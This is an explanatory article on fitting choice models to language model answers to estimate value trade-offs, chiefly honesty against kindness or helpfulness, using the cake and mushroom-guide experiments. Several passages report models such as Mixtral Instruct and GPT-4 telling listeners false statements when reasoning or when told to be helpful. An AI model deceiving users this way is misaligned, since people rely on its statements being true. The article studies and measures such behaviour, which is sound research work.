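# Inferring the value trade-offs of language models with cognitive and economic models of choice

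## What a choice model infers from a language model's answers

A choice model is a mathematical description of how an agent picks one option out of several. Psychologists and economists developed such models for people, and researchers now fit them to large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models can be used to estimate an agent's value trade-off, which is how much of one value it gives up for more of another. For example, when a friend has baked a bad cake and asks how it tasted, no answer is both fully honest and fully kind. An agent that says "Lovely" gives up honesty to be kind, and one that says "Dry, and far too sweet" gives up kindness to be honest.

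Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, tested language models on cases like this one. Each model read a short story that gave the speaker's real opinion of the cake as one to five stars, then picked what the speaker would say from eight phrases. In a plain-language account of the results, *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy and Qian (2025) report that the models often put being informative ahead of being kind by default, and that a simple instruction could shift this balance drastically.

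Separate scores for honesty and kindness, though simpler, can miss how a model trades one value against the other, because most questions don't make the two compete. An assistant can give the correct boiling point of water without being unkind, or console someone after a death without lying. Two assistants can both score 95% on both tests even if one would tell a user that their cake is dry and the other would call it lovely.

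Rating honesty and kindness separately can also make a good compromise look like a poor answer. Murthy and colleagues compare their models with human participants from an earlier experiment. When those participants tried to be both informative and kind about a bad cake, they used indirect phrases more often, such as "not amazing" for a cake worth one star. A rater judging only honesty would mark that down as evasive, and one judging only kindness would find it a bit cold, but it is a sensible answer for someone who wants some of both.

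### Utility, weight and precision

To get from answers to a trade-off, a researcher first gives each answer a score on each value, say from 0 to 1. The choice model combines these scores into a utility, a number for each option such that the agent picks options with higher numbers more often. In the simplest version the utility is a weighted sum:

$$U = w \cdot \text{honesty} + (1 - w) \cdot \text{kindness}$$

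The value weight of honesty, $w$, is how much honesty counts in the utility that best explains the choices. With $w = 0.75$, one unit of honesty counts as much as three units of kindness. The utility summarizes a pattern of choices, so the agent doesn't need to feel anything or compute such a sum internally.

A language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the researcher also needs a rule that turns utilities into probabilities. The usual one is the softmax choice rule, under which an option's probability is proportional to the exponential of precision times utility. For two options A and B:

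$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\beta U_A}}{e^{\beta U_A} + e^{\beta U_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (U_A - U_B)}}$$

The precision $\beta$ measures how closely the choices follow the modelled utilities. At $\beta = 0$ the agent might as well toss a coin. As $\beta$ grows, the agent picks the option with the higher utility almost every time, however small the gap. (Papers write $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for this number, and some call it optimality. It is not the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into generated text, although changing the temperature can change the precision that a fit returns.)

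### Why one menu cannot fix the weight

Suppose the honest answer scores 1 on honesty and 0 on kindness, the kind answer scores 0 and 1, and the language model gives the honest answer 73% of the time. The utility gap between the two answers is $w - (1 - w) = 2w - 1$, and a rate of 73% requires only that $\beta(2w - 1)$ be about 1. Many pairs of weight $w$ and precision $\beta$ meet this condition, so the 73% can't simply be read as the weight. The first three columns below show three such pairs.

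| Honesty weight | Precision | Honest answer, (1, 0) against (0, 1) | Honest answer, (1, 0.5) against (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 | 73% | 88% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 73% | 78% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 73% |

These rows describe very different agents. With a weight of 0.6, the agent values honesty only a little more than kindness but acts on that difference fairly reliably. An agent with a weight of 1 doesn't value kindness at all, and gives the kind answer about a quarter of the time only because its choices are imprecise. The first menu shows only that honesty weighs more than kindness, since a weight below one half can't produce 73% honest answers at any positive precision.

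Comparisons between assistants have the same ambiguity. If one assistant gives the honest answer 73% of the time and another 88%, the second may have a higher honesty weight, or both may have a weight of 0.75, with a precision of 2 for the first and 4 for the second.

A researcher can distinguish the three candidates by changing the options. If the honest answer is made more tactful, so that it scores (1, 0.5), and the kind answer stays at (0, 1), the utility gap becomes $1.5w - 0.5$. The three candidates then predict 88%, 78% and 73%, as the last column shows. The added kindness raises the honest answer's utility in proportion to the weight on kindness, so an agent with an honesty weight of 1 stays at 73%.

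To recover the precision $\beta$ and the honesty weight $w$ from observed choice rates, let $a = \beta w$ and $b = \beta(1 - w)$. The log odds are $a - b$ on the first menu and $a - b/2$ on the second. If the rates are 73% and 78%, the log odds are about 1 and 1.25, so $b = 0.5$ and $a = 1.5$. Since the two weights add up to one, $\beta = a + b = 2$ and $w = a/\beta = 0.75$.

That last step is a convention, and papers differ on it. Bierlaire points out in *Derivation of the logit model* that the data identify only the products of precision and weight. Many economists therefore set the precision to 1 and let the coefficients take any size. They would report 1.5 for honesty and 0.5 for kindness. The ratio, which describes the trade-off, is three to one under both conventions. Larger coefficients in the same ratio mean only that the choices are more precise, so a reader comparing the coefficients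 of two language models should check whether the ratios differ.

Two menus are enough in theory, but the difference between 78% and 73% is small compared with the sampling error. With 100 answers per menu, each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points, and reducing that to 1.4 takes about 1,000 answers per menu. The calculation also assumes that precision is the same for both menus, and a more confusing menu might well lower it.

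### Where the formula comes from

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone described how to infer a scale from inconsistent choices. He started from the fact that one person who compares the same two weights, shades of grey or handwriting samples gives different answers on different occasions. He supposed that each item produces an inner response that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the person picks whichever item produces the stronger response at that moment. The answer changes more often when the typical values are closer together, so the proportion of times the person picks each item measures the distance between those values. In Thurstone's simplest case, a 73% preference puts two items about 0.87 apart, in units of the standard deviation of the fluctuations. He called such a scale "at best an artificial construct".

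In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce started from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on which other options are present. It follows that choice probabilities are proportional to some positive value for each option. Writing that value as an exponential gives the softmax rule.

The axiom gives misleading results when two answers mean nearly the same thing. Suppose the cake example had another kind answer, "delicious", that differed from "lovely" only in wording. The rule would keep the odds of the honest answer against "lovely" at 73 to 27 and give "delicious" the same share as "lovely". The honest answer would then drop from 73% to a little under 58%, although the trade-off hadn't changed. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this kind of objection in 1960, according to *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000),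 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's economics prize. The same problem arises whenever the answer options written for a language model include near-synonyms.

*Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (McFadden, 1972) presents the economic version of the formula, the conditional logit model. McFadden later wrote in Access Magazine that he had drawn on Thurstone, Luce and Marschak. In his version, each person picks the option with the highest utility. Part of that utility depends on things the analyst can record, such as the time and cost of a journey by car or by bus, and the analyst can't observe the rest. If the unobserved parts vary independently and follow one particular bell-shaped curve (the Gumbel distribution), the choice probabilities obey the softmax rule, and the precision is inversely proportional to the spread of the unobserved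 part. Economists use the term random utility model for any model that adds random noise to each option's utility and assumes people choose the option with the highest total.

Psychologists and economists use the same formula but disagree about where the randomness comes from. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the psychological interpretation treats choice as inherently probabilistic, while McFadden's approach treats it as deterministic and attributes the randomness to what the analyst doesn't know. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) applies the distinction between systematic utility and error to language models that shop on a user's behalf, and cites work that estimates how much such models would pay for features of a hotel room.

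In machine learning, reinforcement learning trains a system to collect a reward that its developers specify. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Murthy and colleagues place their work in this tradition. Developers train assistants on human feedback, which implicitly carries human objectives, and a fitted choice model offers a way to examine the reward function that a language model has learned from that feedback.

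### Three ways to read an answer

Researchers can usually observe only a human participant's choices, but with a language model they can also observe the probability of each choice. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If the prompt requires a reply of only "A" or "B", the researcher can read the probabilities of those two tokens without sampling any answers. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) do this for open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect, and prove that token scores plus sampling noise form an exact random utility model.

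The noise in a language model's answers comes from the sampling procedure, not from fluctuations in the chooser's mind or factors the analyst can't observe. The temperature sets the amount of noise. The procedure divides every token score by the temperature, so a gap in scores that gives an answer a 73% probability at temperature 1 gives it 88% at temperature 0.5 and practically 100% near zero. As the temperature falls, the fitted precision rises and the weight stays the same.

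Companies usually hide the token scores of their most capable models, so Buchanan and Foster ask these models the same question many times and count the answers. Murthy and colleagues also fit their model to counts, and they shuffle the order of the eight phrases for every query so that a bias toward any position, such as the first, averages out. Counting works on any system that returns text, but it adds sampling error. It also fails at very low temperatures, where the model gives the same answer every time and the counts show only which option ranks first.

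Many current models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the token probabilities for the answer then depend on that reasoning. If the reasoning ends with the conclusion that the speaker should be frank, the probability of the frank option will often be close to 1. After different reasoning, it may be close to 0. The rate at which the model gives the frank answer is an average over many such reasoning texts, so the researcher has to sample whole responses, including the reasoning.

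These readings can disagree, sometimes badly. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with the written answers of instruction-tuned models (models with extra training in following requests) on multiple-choice questions. The first token heavily misrepresented the written answer and was more sensitive to the format of the prompt. The paper's warning is strongest for sensitive topics, where a model may refuse to answer. One likely reason for the mismatch is that a model may open with "Well" or "I would", which leaves little probability for the labels "A" and "B". One of Buchanan and Foster's checks measures the share of probability that falls on the permitted labels. *Look at the Text* (2024) altered the questions and found that the written answers were more robust than the first-token readings. The two were about equally robust for Mistral, the only model tested whose first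 token matched its text.

Both comparisons used models that are now old, but a newer result on mathematics problems is consistent with them. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to begin their solutions with tokens they would rarely have used. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma4-31B gave its top-ranked first token a probability of 99.5% and its twentieth-ranked about 0.00003%, yet its solutions were correct almost as often after the unlikely openings. In the base version, accuracy fell from 70% after the top-ranked token to 55% after the twentieth. This result may not fully carry over to conflicts of values. Still, the tuned model's near-certainty about its first token seems to reflect a habit of phrasing more than a judgement about which solution is better, so a choice model fitted to such probabilities could return an unjustifiably high precision.

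The evidence on reasoning is less clear. Murthy and colleagues estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the speaker wants to come across as informative rather than kind. The estimate was 0.23 higher with a small amount of reasoning than with none, and 0.21 higher with a medium amount. However, part of this comparison was between different models (for OpenAI, GPT-4o without reasoning and o4-mini with it), so it's unclear how much of the shift comes from the reasoning. Buchanan and Foster liken their forced single-token choices to fast, intuitive judgement in people rather than deliberation. Sampled text answers seem the safest data for predicting what an assistant will tell its users, with reasoning switched on if the assistant normally uses it. Token probabilities take less computation and have no sampling error, and they are a reasonable substitute where someone has checked that they match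 the text answers.

Researchers have fitted several kinds of choice model to answers collected in these ways. A two-value softmax model, like the one for the cake, estimates a single weight, such as the weight of honesty relative to helpfulness. A Rational Speech Act model of politeness describes a speaker who chooses words by reasoning about how a listener will interpret them, and who weighs being informative, being kind and making a particular impression. Models of pairwise comparisons give each of many outcomes its own utility. Researchers can use these utilities to calculate exchange rates, meaning how much of one good has the same fitted utility as one unit of another. Economic models of lotteries, delayed payments and divisions of money estimate attitudes to risk, time and fairness. Error models add a lapse rate, which is the share of choices the agent makes without regard to the utilities.

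## Designing choices that separate two values: honesty against helpfulness

The simplest of these models estimates a single weight, and whether the answers can determine it depends largely on how often the two values favor different options on the menus. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, gave language models a task in which honesty and helpfulness often conflict, and fitted one weight to the answers. They tested models from 2023, so their numbers are out of date, but their design is still worth studying in detail, partly because some of the fitted weights are misleading.

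### The mushroom guide

The task began as an experiment on people. Researchers often study communication with reference games, in which a speaker knows which of several objects is the target and says a word to help a listener pick it. In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) simulated one speaker whose only goal was to give the listener true beliefs and another whose only goal was to increase the listener's reward. The two behaved identically in a reference game because only the target has any value, so a listener who knows which object is the target also knows which one to pick.

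The replacement is called signaling bandits, after the "multi-armed bandit", a problem in which a player chooses among actions with unknown payoffs. Each object has several features, each worth some number of points, and the object's value is the sum of those points. The speaker may only state what one feature is worth and can't name the best object.

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) ran this game with people in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, and Liu and colleagues gave the same game to language models. The speaker is a tour guide in a forest, and the listener is a tourist who knows nothing about mushrooms. The guide can make one statement about a color or a pattern before the tourist picks one of three mushrooms. In one version, green is worth +2, red 0 and blue −2, while spots are worth +1, a solid pattern 0 and stripes −1. The guide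 can claim that any of these six features has any whole-number value from −2 to +2, so there are 30 possible statements, six of them true.

In this task, a true statement is no longer always useful. "Green is +2" is true but doesn't help in a patch without green mushrooms, while "Spots are +2" is false but can lead the tourist to the best mushroom in the patch. The 2021 simulations covered all 84 ways to pick three objects out of nine. A simulated guide designed only to produce true beliefs earned the tourist 0.54 points on average. One that maximized the tourist's expected reward earned 1.28 points, but only 36% of its statements were true. Telling the truth therefore often reduces the tourist's reward, and researchers need this conflict to measure the trade-off.

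### How the formulas score a statement

Liu and colleagues base both scores on the philosopher H. P. Grice's maxims of conversation, under which speakers should say only what they believe and should be relevant. The honesty score is $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one.

Helpfulness is the average value of the mushroom the tourist ends up with, so the researcher has to model the tourist as well. After hearing statement $u$, the tourist expects some value $R_L(a,u)$ from each mushroom $a$ and picks by the softmax rule, with a listener precision $\beta_L$:

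$$\pi_L(a \mid u) \propto e^{\beta_L R_L(a,u)}$$

If $R(a)$ is the mushroom's real value, the helpfulness of the statement is

$$U_{\text{help}}(u) = \sum_a \pi_L(a \mid u)\, R(a)$$

The guide's utility is a mixture of the two scores, and the guide picks statements by the softmax rule with a speaker precision $\beta_S$:

$$U(u) = \lambda\, U_{\text{help}}(u) + (1-\lambda)\, U_{\text{honesty}}(u), \qquad P(u) \propto e^{\beta_S U(u)}$$

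Here $\lambda$ is the weight on helpfulness, so the honesty weight $w$ in the cake example corresponds to $1-\lambda$. A guide cares only about truth when $\lambda = 0$ and only about what the tourist picks when $\lambda = 1$.

In one example, a patch has a red spotted mushroom worth 1, a red solid one worth 0 and a blue striped one worth −3. The tourist has a precision of 3 and expects 0 from any feature the guide doesn't mention. After "Spots are +1", the tourist expects 1, 0 and 0 from the three mushrooms. The tourist then picks the spotted one with probability $e^3/(e^3+2)$, or 91%, and each of the others with probability 4.5%. The helpfulness is $0.91 \times 1 + 0.045 \times 0 - 0.045 \times 3$, or about 0.77. The same steps give the other scores below.

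| Statement | Honesty | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Spots are +1 | +1 | 0.77 |
| Blue is −2 | +1 | 0.50 |
| Red is 0 | +1 | −0.67 |
| Spots are +2 | −1 | 0.99 |
| Red is +1 | −1 | 0.41 |
| Spots are −2 | −1 | −1.50 |

The exaggeration "Spots are +2" helps the tourist most, because it raises the chance of picking the spotted mushroom to over 99%. But it is only 0.21 points more helpful than the true version, and it is 2 units less honest. The exaggeration has the higher utility only if $0.21\lambda > 2(1-\lambda)$, which requires $\lambda$ to be above about 0.90.

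The value of $\lambda$ depends on how the researcher scales the two scores, so a $\lambda$ of 0.5 doesn't mean that a guide is half willing to lie. If false statements scored 0 on honesty instead of −1, the same lie would win from about 0.82 upward. A reader can compare two values of $\lambda$ only if they come from the same scoring.

### Choosing among 30 statements

Liu and colleagues tested seven models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, and the base and chat versions of Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A base model is trained only to continue text, and the chat versions here were trained further with human feedback. In the first experiment, each model composed its own four-word message, such as "Spotted is worth +1", and the researchers sampled 30 responses for each patch. They ran everything twice, once with a default prompt and once with a chain-of-thought prompt, which asks the model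 to write out its reasoning before the message.

The table below gives the results. A statement is helpful here if it improves the tourist's expected outcome. A Bayes factor of 12 means that the answers are 12 times as probable under the hypothesis that $\lambda$ is higher with reasoning as under the hypothesis that it is the same in both conditions.

| Model | λ, default | λ, reasoning | True statements, default → reasoning | Helpful statements, default → reasoning | Bayes factor |
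|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 41% → 56% | 51% → 87% | $4 \times 10^{68}$ |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.68 | 0.90 | 59% → 57% | 74% → 94% | $10^{26}$ |
| Mixtral | 0.55 | 0.65 | 63% → 55% | 61% → 60% | 1.9 |
| Mixtral Instruct | 0.50 | 0.85 | 91% → 57% | 72% → 83% | $10^{180}$ |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.15 | 0.30 | 98% → 96% | 66% → 73% | $2 \times 10^{15}$ |
| GPT-4 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 100% → 100% | 90% → 91% | $3 \times 10^{-11}$ |
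| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.32 | 0.35 | 100% → 100% | 89% → 90% | 12 |

With the default prompt, both chat versions were more truthful and more helpful than their base versions. Liu and colleagues conclude that training on human feedback improved both values, and that reasoning pushed four of the seven models strongly toward helpfulness.

The raw percentages complicate the second conclusion. Mixtral Instruct did tell many more lies when it reasoned, but Llama 2 Chat stayed about as truthful and mostly became more helpful. A higher $\lambda$ means only that helpfulness gained weight relative to honesty, and the base version of Llama 2 became *more* truthful with reasoning even though its $\lambda$ rose from 0.56 to 0.80. Its speaker precision, $\beta_S$, doubled from 1 to 2, so the effective weight on honesty, $\beta_S(1-\lambda)$, hardly changed (from 0.44 to 0.40), while the effective weight on helpfulness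 nearly tripled.

Some of the lies were also mistakes. Liu and colleagues print a Llama 2 Chat response that is meant to steer the tourist to a striped red mushroom worth 1 and falsely states "Striped is worth +2". The patch also contained a striped green mushroom worth −1, so the lie recommends both equally. With a listener precision of 3, its helpfulness is about 0, while the true "Red is worth +1" would have scored 0.77. Their Mixtral Instruct example states that green is worth +1 when it is worth −1. That lie scores 0.82, while the true "Spotted is worth +2" would have scored 0.99. No $\lambda$ makes either lie the better choice. Because the fit adjusts only $\lambda$ and the two precisions, some of this confusion can inflate the estimated preference for helpfulness.

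### Why GPT-4 never lied and still got a third

GPT-4 made only true statements, yet its helpfulness weight is about a third, more than twice that of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which made a few false statements.

The estimate of the weight $\lambda$ comes from GPT-4's choices among true statements. A guide with $\lambda = 0$ would pick one of the six truths at random, including useless ones such as "Red is 0". GPT-4 picked a helpful truth about 90% of the time, which only a positive $\lambda$ can explain. Those choices fix the product $\beta_S\lambda$ at roughly 2.8. GPT-4 told no lies, so $\beta_S(1-\lambda)$ must be large, but its exact size can't be determined from these choices. The rows below all have the same product $\beta_S\lambda$ and give the odds for two comparisons in the worked patch.

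| λ | Speaker precision | "Spots are +1" over "Blue is −2" (both true) | "Spots are +1" over "Spots are +2" (a lie) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 5 | 2.2 to 1 | 45 to 1 |
| 0.35 | 8 | 2.2 to 1 | 18,000 to 1 |
| 0.28 | 10 | 2.2 to 1 | about a million to 1 |
| 0.10 | 28 | 2.2 to 1 | about $4 \times 10^{21}$ to 1 |

With 24 false statements to choose from, a guide like the one in the first row would lie often enough for anyone to notice. The other three would probably tell no lies in a couple of thousand answers. This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that the data couldn't determine a single set of parameter values even in principle. More answers from the same patches would help very little.

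The data then can't settle the estimate alone, and here the search range partly determined it. Liu and colleagues tried speaker precisions from 1 to 10. A product of 2.8 within that range requires a $\lambda$ of at least 0.28, and GPT-4's estimates of 0.35 and 0.32 are just above this minimum. A wider search would probably have returned a smaller $\lambda$ from the same answers. The small differences between the two GPT-4 models, and between reasoning and no reasoning within each, therefore mean very little.

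The patches couldn't have settled the matter. At $\lambda = 0.35$, a lie is worth telling only if it gains the tourist more than $2 \times 0.65/0.35$, or about 3.7 points, over the best true statement. No patch seems to offer a gain close to that.

### Speak or stay silent

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the model a single statement, so it could not choose a better true one, and asked, "Would you say this or stay silent?" If the guide stays silent, the tourist picks at random.

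In the worked patch, a random pick is worth −0.67 on average. The false statement "Red is +1" raises this by 1.08 points, to 0.41, by steering the tourist away from the blue mushroom. If silence scores 0 on honesty, a guide will choose a lie that gains $g$ points over silence when $\lambda g > 1-\lambda$, or $\lambda > 1/(1+g)$, which is 0.48 here. In a patch with a blue spotted mushroom (−1), a red solid one (0) and a green solid one (+2), the true statement "Spots are +1" leads the tourist to the worst of the three, and only a guide with $\lambda$ below about 0.46 would say it. The free choice between a truth and an exaggeration had its threshold at 0.90, so these menus are far more informative about speakers in the middle of the range.

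Sumers and colleagues found in 2023 that people made a graded trade-off between the two values rather than putting one strictly first. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, a page in an online library of formalized linguistic theories, gives the human weight on relevance in this task as 0.75 without special instructions, 0.15 after an instruction favoring truth and 0.90 after one favoring relevance. GPT-4 Turbo with reasoning had a neutral weight of 0.06. When the prompt told it that its job was to make sure tourists chose tasty mushrooms and that it was allowed to lie, the weight rose to 0.75, matching the uninstructed human weight. Liu and colleagues call this pattern human-like, but the comparison is loose because people answered on a slider and the language models answered yes or no.

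The estimate of 0.06 also understates GPT-4 Turbo's sensitivity to helpfulness. Liu and colleagues plotted how often the model made a statement against how helpful the statement was. Under the neutral prompt, the model refused to make false statements however helpful they were, and made true ones only when they helped. A weighted sum can't represent a speaker that requires both truth and helpfulness, because enough helpfulness always makes up for a lie in the sum. To account for the refused lies, the fit had to push $\lambda$ toward zero, so the estimate barely reflects the model's preference for helpful statements among the true ones.

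#### Llama 2's uniform answers

With the default prompts, Llama 2 Chat stayed silent every time, and the base version of Llama 2 agreed to say almost everything. Liu and colleagues therefore left Llama 2 out of their chart of fitted weights for this experiment, though their full table includes the fits with reasoning. A model that never speaks gives the same answer whether the statement is true or false, helpful or harmful, so its answers carry no information about $\lambda$.

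The sampling temperature may have hidden some variation in the models' choices. Liu and colleagues ran the Llama models at 0.1, the Mixtral models at 0.7 and the GPT models at 1. A model that would choose silence 73% of the time at temperature 1 would choose it 99.995% of the time at 0.1. A higher temperature or the token probabilities might have revealed some variation.

Base Mixtral stayed in the chart with a $\lambda$ of 1.00, which Liu and colleagues describe as a strong preference for helpfulness. The raw numbers don't really support this. Base Llama 2 agreed to statements indiscriminately, so its answers show that about 31% of the test statements were true and 59% were helpful. Of the statements that base Mixtral agreed to make, 30% were true and 60% were helpful, about what random selection would produce. Its fitted precision was 1, the lowest the search allowed. It agreed to speak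 75% of the time, and since most of the statements were false and the average one was slightly helpful, the fit could explain such frequent agreement only by giving helpfulness a high weight. With a separate parameter for the tendency to say yes, the fit might have shown no preference at all.

### Houses and restaurant dishes

The third experiment used the same structure with two new stories. The model was either a realtor in a new town, where each house had a location and a style, or a waiter in a restaurant, where each dish had a base and a protein. Liu and colleagues ran only the three GPT models in this experiment. The table gives $\lambda$ with reasoning for all three stories.

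| Model | Story | No instruction | Told to be honest | Told to be helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Mushrooms | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| | Houses | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| | Restaurant | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4 | Mushrooms | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| | Houses | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| | Restaurant | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mushrooms | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| | Houses | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
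| | Restaurant | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

GPT-4 Turbo responded to the helpfulness instruction in the same way in every setting. GPT-3.5 Turbo put less weight on helpfulness after being told to care about it. GPT-4 followed the instruction in the forest setting but seemingly did not respond to it as a realtor or a waiter. Liu and colleagues conclude that only GPT-4 Turbo could be steered in these settings.

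The helpfulness instruction clearly did make GPT-4 willing to say false things, however. The share of its statements about houses that were true fell from 95% without instructions to 49% with the instruction, and in the restaurant it fell from 100% to 48%. For houses, part of the change showed up as a drop in the fitted precision from 2 to 1. In the restaurant, the precision was 1 with and without the instruction, and $\lambda$ still rose only from 0.00 to 0.13.

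A low $\lambda$ in these stories doesn't always mean that the model readily makes true statements, either. As a waiter without instructions, GPT-4 made only 6% of the offered statements when it reasoned, all of them true. A speaker who cared only about honesty should have made every true statement on offer. If the restaurant story offered about as many true statements as the forest story, GPT-4 left out most of them.

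In one printed response, GPT-4 Turbo declines to tell a helpful lie about red mushrooms because a wrong fact could mislead the tourists "in different circumstances". That is a concern about the tourists' later choices, but the formula counts only the present patch as helpfulness, so the fit records the refusal as honesty. In their 2021 simulations, Sumers and colleagues had already found that a reward-maximizing speaker tells the truth more often when it considers more than the present patch. Its share of true statements rose from 36% to 53% when it considered all nine objects instead of three, and with perfect precision it told the truth every time.

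### Evidence from newer models

Models trained to reason at length have since replaced the ones in these experiments, and how reasoning affects honesty is still unclear. *Think Before You Lie: How Reasoning Leads to Honesty* (2026) compares how likely a model is to answer honestly when it must reply at once with how likely it is after writing some sentences of reasoning. Murthy and colleagues also found that models that reasoned put more weight on being informative. Neither result directly contradicts the mushroom experiments, in which the effect of reasoning varied from model to model. In the speak-or-stay-silent task, for example, reasoning lowered GPT-4 Turbo's weight on helpfulness from 0.18 to 0.06. The Llama and Mixtral results from 2024 are weak evidence that reasoning generally makes language models less honest.

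*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tests eight newer models as advisers whose interests differ from those of the person they advise. It uses Crawford and Sobel's classic economic model, in which such an adviser does best in equilibrium by giving vague answers that only narrow the truth down to a range. When told how many ranges there should be, the models with stronger reasoning could work out the exact ranges, and the strongest did so in 84 to 99% of its messages. The other models never did. But vagueness made the adviser worse off in 29 of 32 conditions, because the listener had already adjusted to the adviser's habits. Honesty therefore also served the adviser's interests, and, as the paper notes, the results don't show what the models would do if vagueness served those interests better.

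The paper also warns that the fitting itself can mislead. Its planned estimation procedure sorted the models with confidence into types that were false, and none of the procedure's own checks could have caught the error. The researchers noticed it only when they scored the models' raw answers without fitting anything, and they now consider such a measurement a requirement. Scoring raw answers also exposes weak points in the mushroom results, where the shares of true and helpful statements often support a different conclusion from $\lambda$.

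### Building the menus

A researcher who designs a new task can check for most of these problems before collecting any answers. The scores of all the options are known in advance, so the researcher can calculate how strongly the two values correlate across the menus. If the more honest option is nearly always the more helpful one, the menus need changing, however many there are. All four combinations should occur often: true and helpful, true and harmful, false and helpful, and false and harmful. Options that are both false and harmful are useful because a model that picks one has probably made an error rather than shown a preference.

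The menus should also include choices that are hard for the agent being tested, because picking an option that wins at every plausible weight gives no information about the model's own weight. Researchers can use the threshold formula to design these hard choices. When the alternative is silence, lies that gain the listener 4, 1 and 0.25 points have thresholds at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A small pilot can roughly locate a model's $\lambda$, and the main experiment can then include more menus with thresholds near that value. If the model never lies even for the largest gain, researchers should report an upper bound on $\lambda$ instead of a single estimate.

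Order and labels need shuffling, because language models can favor a word or a position regardless of what it stands for. Liu and colleagues shuffled which color or pattern had which value, whether colors or patterns had the larger values, and the order in which features and values appeared. However, their prompts always list saying the statement as the first option and staying silent as the second. A model that favors the first option would look talkative, and in this fit talkativeness can be mistaken for helpfulness. Liu and colleagues also began some weaker models' answers with words such as "Answer: I would", which may have biased the result in either direction.

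Researchers need several cover stories to tell a general trade-off from a reaction to one scenario, as GPT-4's drop from 0.70 to 0.15 illustrates. Ideally, only the story changes between conditions. The honesty instruction for the realtor mentioned losing a license and the one for the waiter mentioned being rude to the chefs, so the threat or the appeal to manners could explain part of any difference between those conditions.

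Finally, the researcher should decide beforehand how to handle invalid answers and report how many there were in each condition. Liu and colleagues discarded any message that didn't contain exactly one feature and one value. For Mixtral Instruct, this removed 37.5% of the default answers but only 5.9% of those with reasoning. Among the valid answers, the share of true statements fell from 91% by default to 57% with reasoning, the comparison with the largest Bayes factor in the study. As a share of all answers, valid true statements were 57% by default and 54% with reasoning. If all the discarded default answers had been false, there would be hardly any drop in honesty. That is unlikely, but readers can calculate this extreme case only because the paper reports the share of valid answers for each condition.

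## Fitting a model of polite speech with several competing goals

A statement about mushrooms in Liu and colleagues' task is either true or false, but polite speech often falls between the plain truth and a lie. Someone who calls a one-star cake "not amazing" tells the truth without revealing how bad the cake was. To explain why people choose such phrases, psychologists modeled speakers as wanting to make a particular impression on the listener, as well as to be informative and kind.

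Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, turned this idea into a Rational Speech Act model, in which the speaker reasons about the listener and the listener reasons about why the speaker chose those words. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes an earlier version, in which the speaker only weighs conveying information against protecting the listener's self-image. *I won't lie, it wasn't amazing* says that a conflict between these two goals sometimes produces white lies, and extends the model to indirect remarks like the one in its title.

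### Two speakers and two listeners

The 2020 model has four layers. A literal listener knows only what words mean. A first speaker talks to the literal listener, a pragmatic listener interprets the first speaker, and a second speaker talks to the pragmatic listener. The second speaker stands for the person or language model under study, and the other three layers describe what that speaker assumes about conversation.

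Consider a small example with invented numbers, in which a cake deserves one, two or three stars and the speaker can call it "terrible", "not amazing" or "amazing". Let $\theta(u,s)$ be the probability that phrase $u$ is true of a cake with $s$ stars. The literal listener $L_0$ combines this with the prior probability of each rating:

$$P_{L_0}(s \mid u) \propto \theta(u,s)\,P(s)$$

Suppose people accept "not amazing" 90% of the time for a cake with one star, 90% for two stars and 20% for three. If all three ratings are equally likely beforehand, the literal listener divides the percentage for each rating by the sum of all three and gets probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10% for one, two and three stars. The table gives the listener's beliefs after each phrase.

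| Phrase | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | Expected stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| terrible | 90% | 8% | 2% | 1.12 |
| not amazing | 45% | 45% | 10% | 1.65 |
| amazing | 2% | 8% | 90% | 2.88 |

The first speaker $S_1$ wants the literal listener to guess the right rating and also to feel good. The weight on being informative is $\phi$:

$$U_{S_1}(u; s, \phi) = \phi \ln P_{L_0}(s \mid u) + (1-\phi)\, \mathbb{E}_{L_0}[V(s) \mid u]$$

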